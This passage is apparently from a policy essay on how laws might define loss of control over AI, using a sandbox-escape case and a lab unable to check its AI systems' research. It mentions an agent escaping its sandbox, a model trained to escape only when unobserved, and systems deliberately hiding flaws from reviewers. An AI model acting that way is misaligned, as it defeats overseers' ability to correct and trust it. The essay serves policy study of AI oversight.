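A definition based on capability precursors covers the abilities a model would need before it could cause a catastrophe. It gives early warning in both cases, because testers could have found the agent's hacking skill and the research systems' competence months beforehand.

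But the warning is the same whether a model leaves its sandbox unprompted or because testers told it to. It is also the same for a company that cannot check its AI systems' work and a rival that uses equally capable systems and checks everything. Capability thresholds also become less useful as ordinary commercial models pass them.

If loss of control is defined by the state of control, the escape counts, because the agent was out of its developer's control for four hours. The July 2026 blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule this way, counting any model that breaks out of its sandbox as having escaped control. It also warns that counting escapes can mislead, because a developer can lower the count by training a model not to escape or by accidentally training it to escape only when nobody is watching, and both look like progress from outside.

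This definition works best for the research company. Its staff can direct the systems and switch them off, but they cannot correct mistakes that they cannot find, so they have lost part of their control even if no system has evaded them. This loss is hard to measure. One method, which software engineers have used since the 1970s, is to plant known errors in a program and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 190 of 200 planted flaws one year and only 80 the next. If the systems introduce 50 serious flaws a month and reviewers catch those at the same rates, the number they miss rises from two or three a month to 30. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 40% would be strong evidence of lost control, although the test would overstate the reviewers' performance if the systems' own flaws were subtler than the planted ones or if a system was hiding them deliberately.

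A law can combine capabilities, test results and possible outcomes, using each for the purpose it suits best. Developers whose systems have certain capabilities would have to run tests of control. They would have to restrict or stop a system if the tests showed more loss of control than is tolerable, and that limit would depend on the possible outcome. An agent that schedules meetings could therefore be less reliable before anyone needed to intervene than one that can change the training code or shut down a power station.

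| Definition | The sandbox escape | The research nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Not a catastrophe, but possible evidence of a future one | No incident until a later model does harm |
| Capability precursors | Reached, perhaps long before the escape | Reached, whether or not people can check the work |
| State of control | Lost for four hours | Partly lost, with no date for its return |
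| Combination | Report it, repair the sandbox and cut the agent's permissions | Slow or stop the research until the checks work again |

The combination treats the quieter case at the research company more severely than the four-hour escape. That seems right even though the escape looks alarming, because people ended it and can learn from it, while nobody at the research company knows what there is to end.

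The main drawback of a combination is complexity. Lawmakers would have to define more terms, and developers would have more tests to dispute. If developers also chose the passing scores, a combination could be as permissive as the present frameworks. But a legislature could let developers design the tests and still specify some results that require a response, such as a reviewers' catch rate below a stated level.

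In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A fixed speed limit would restrict companies equally, however well they check their systems' work. Tying the limit to the share of errors that reviewers catch would let companies with better checks go faster, and would give all companies a commercial reason to keep their reviewers competent.
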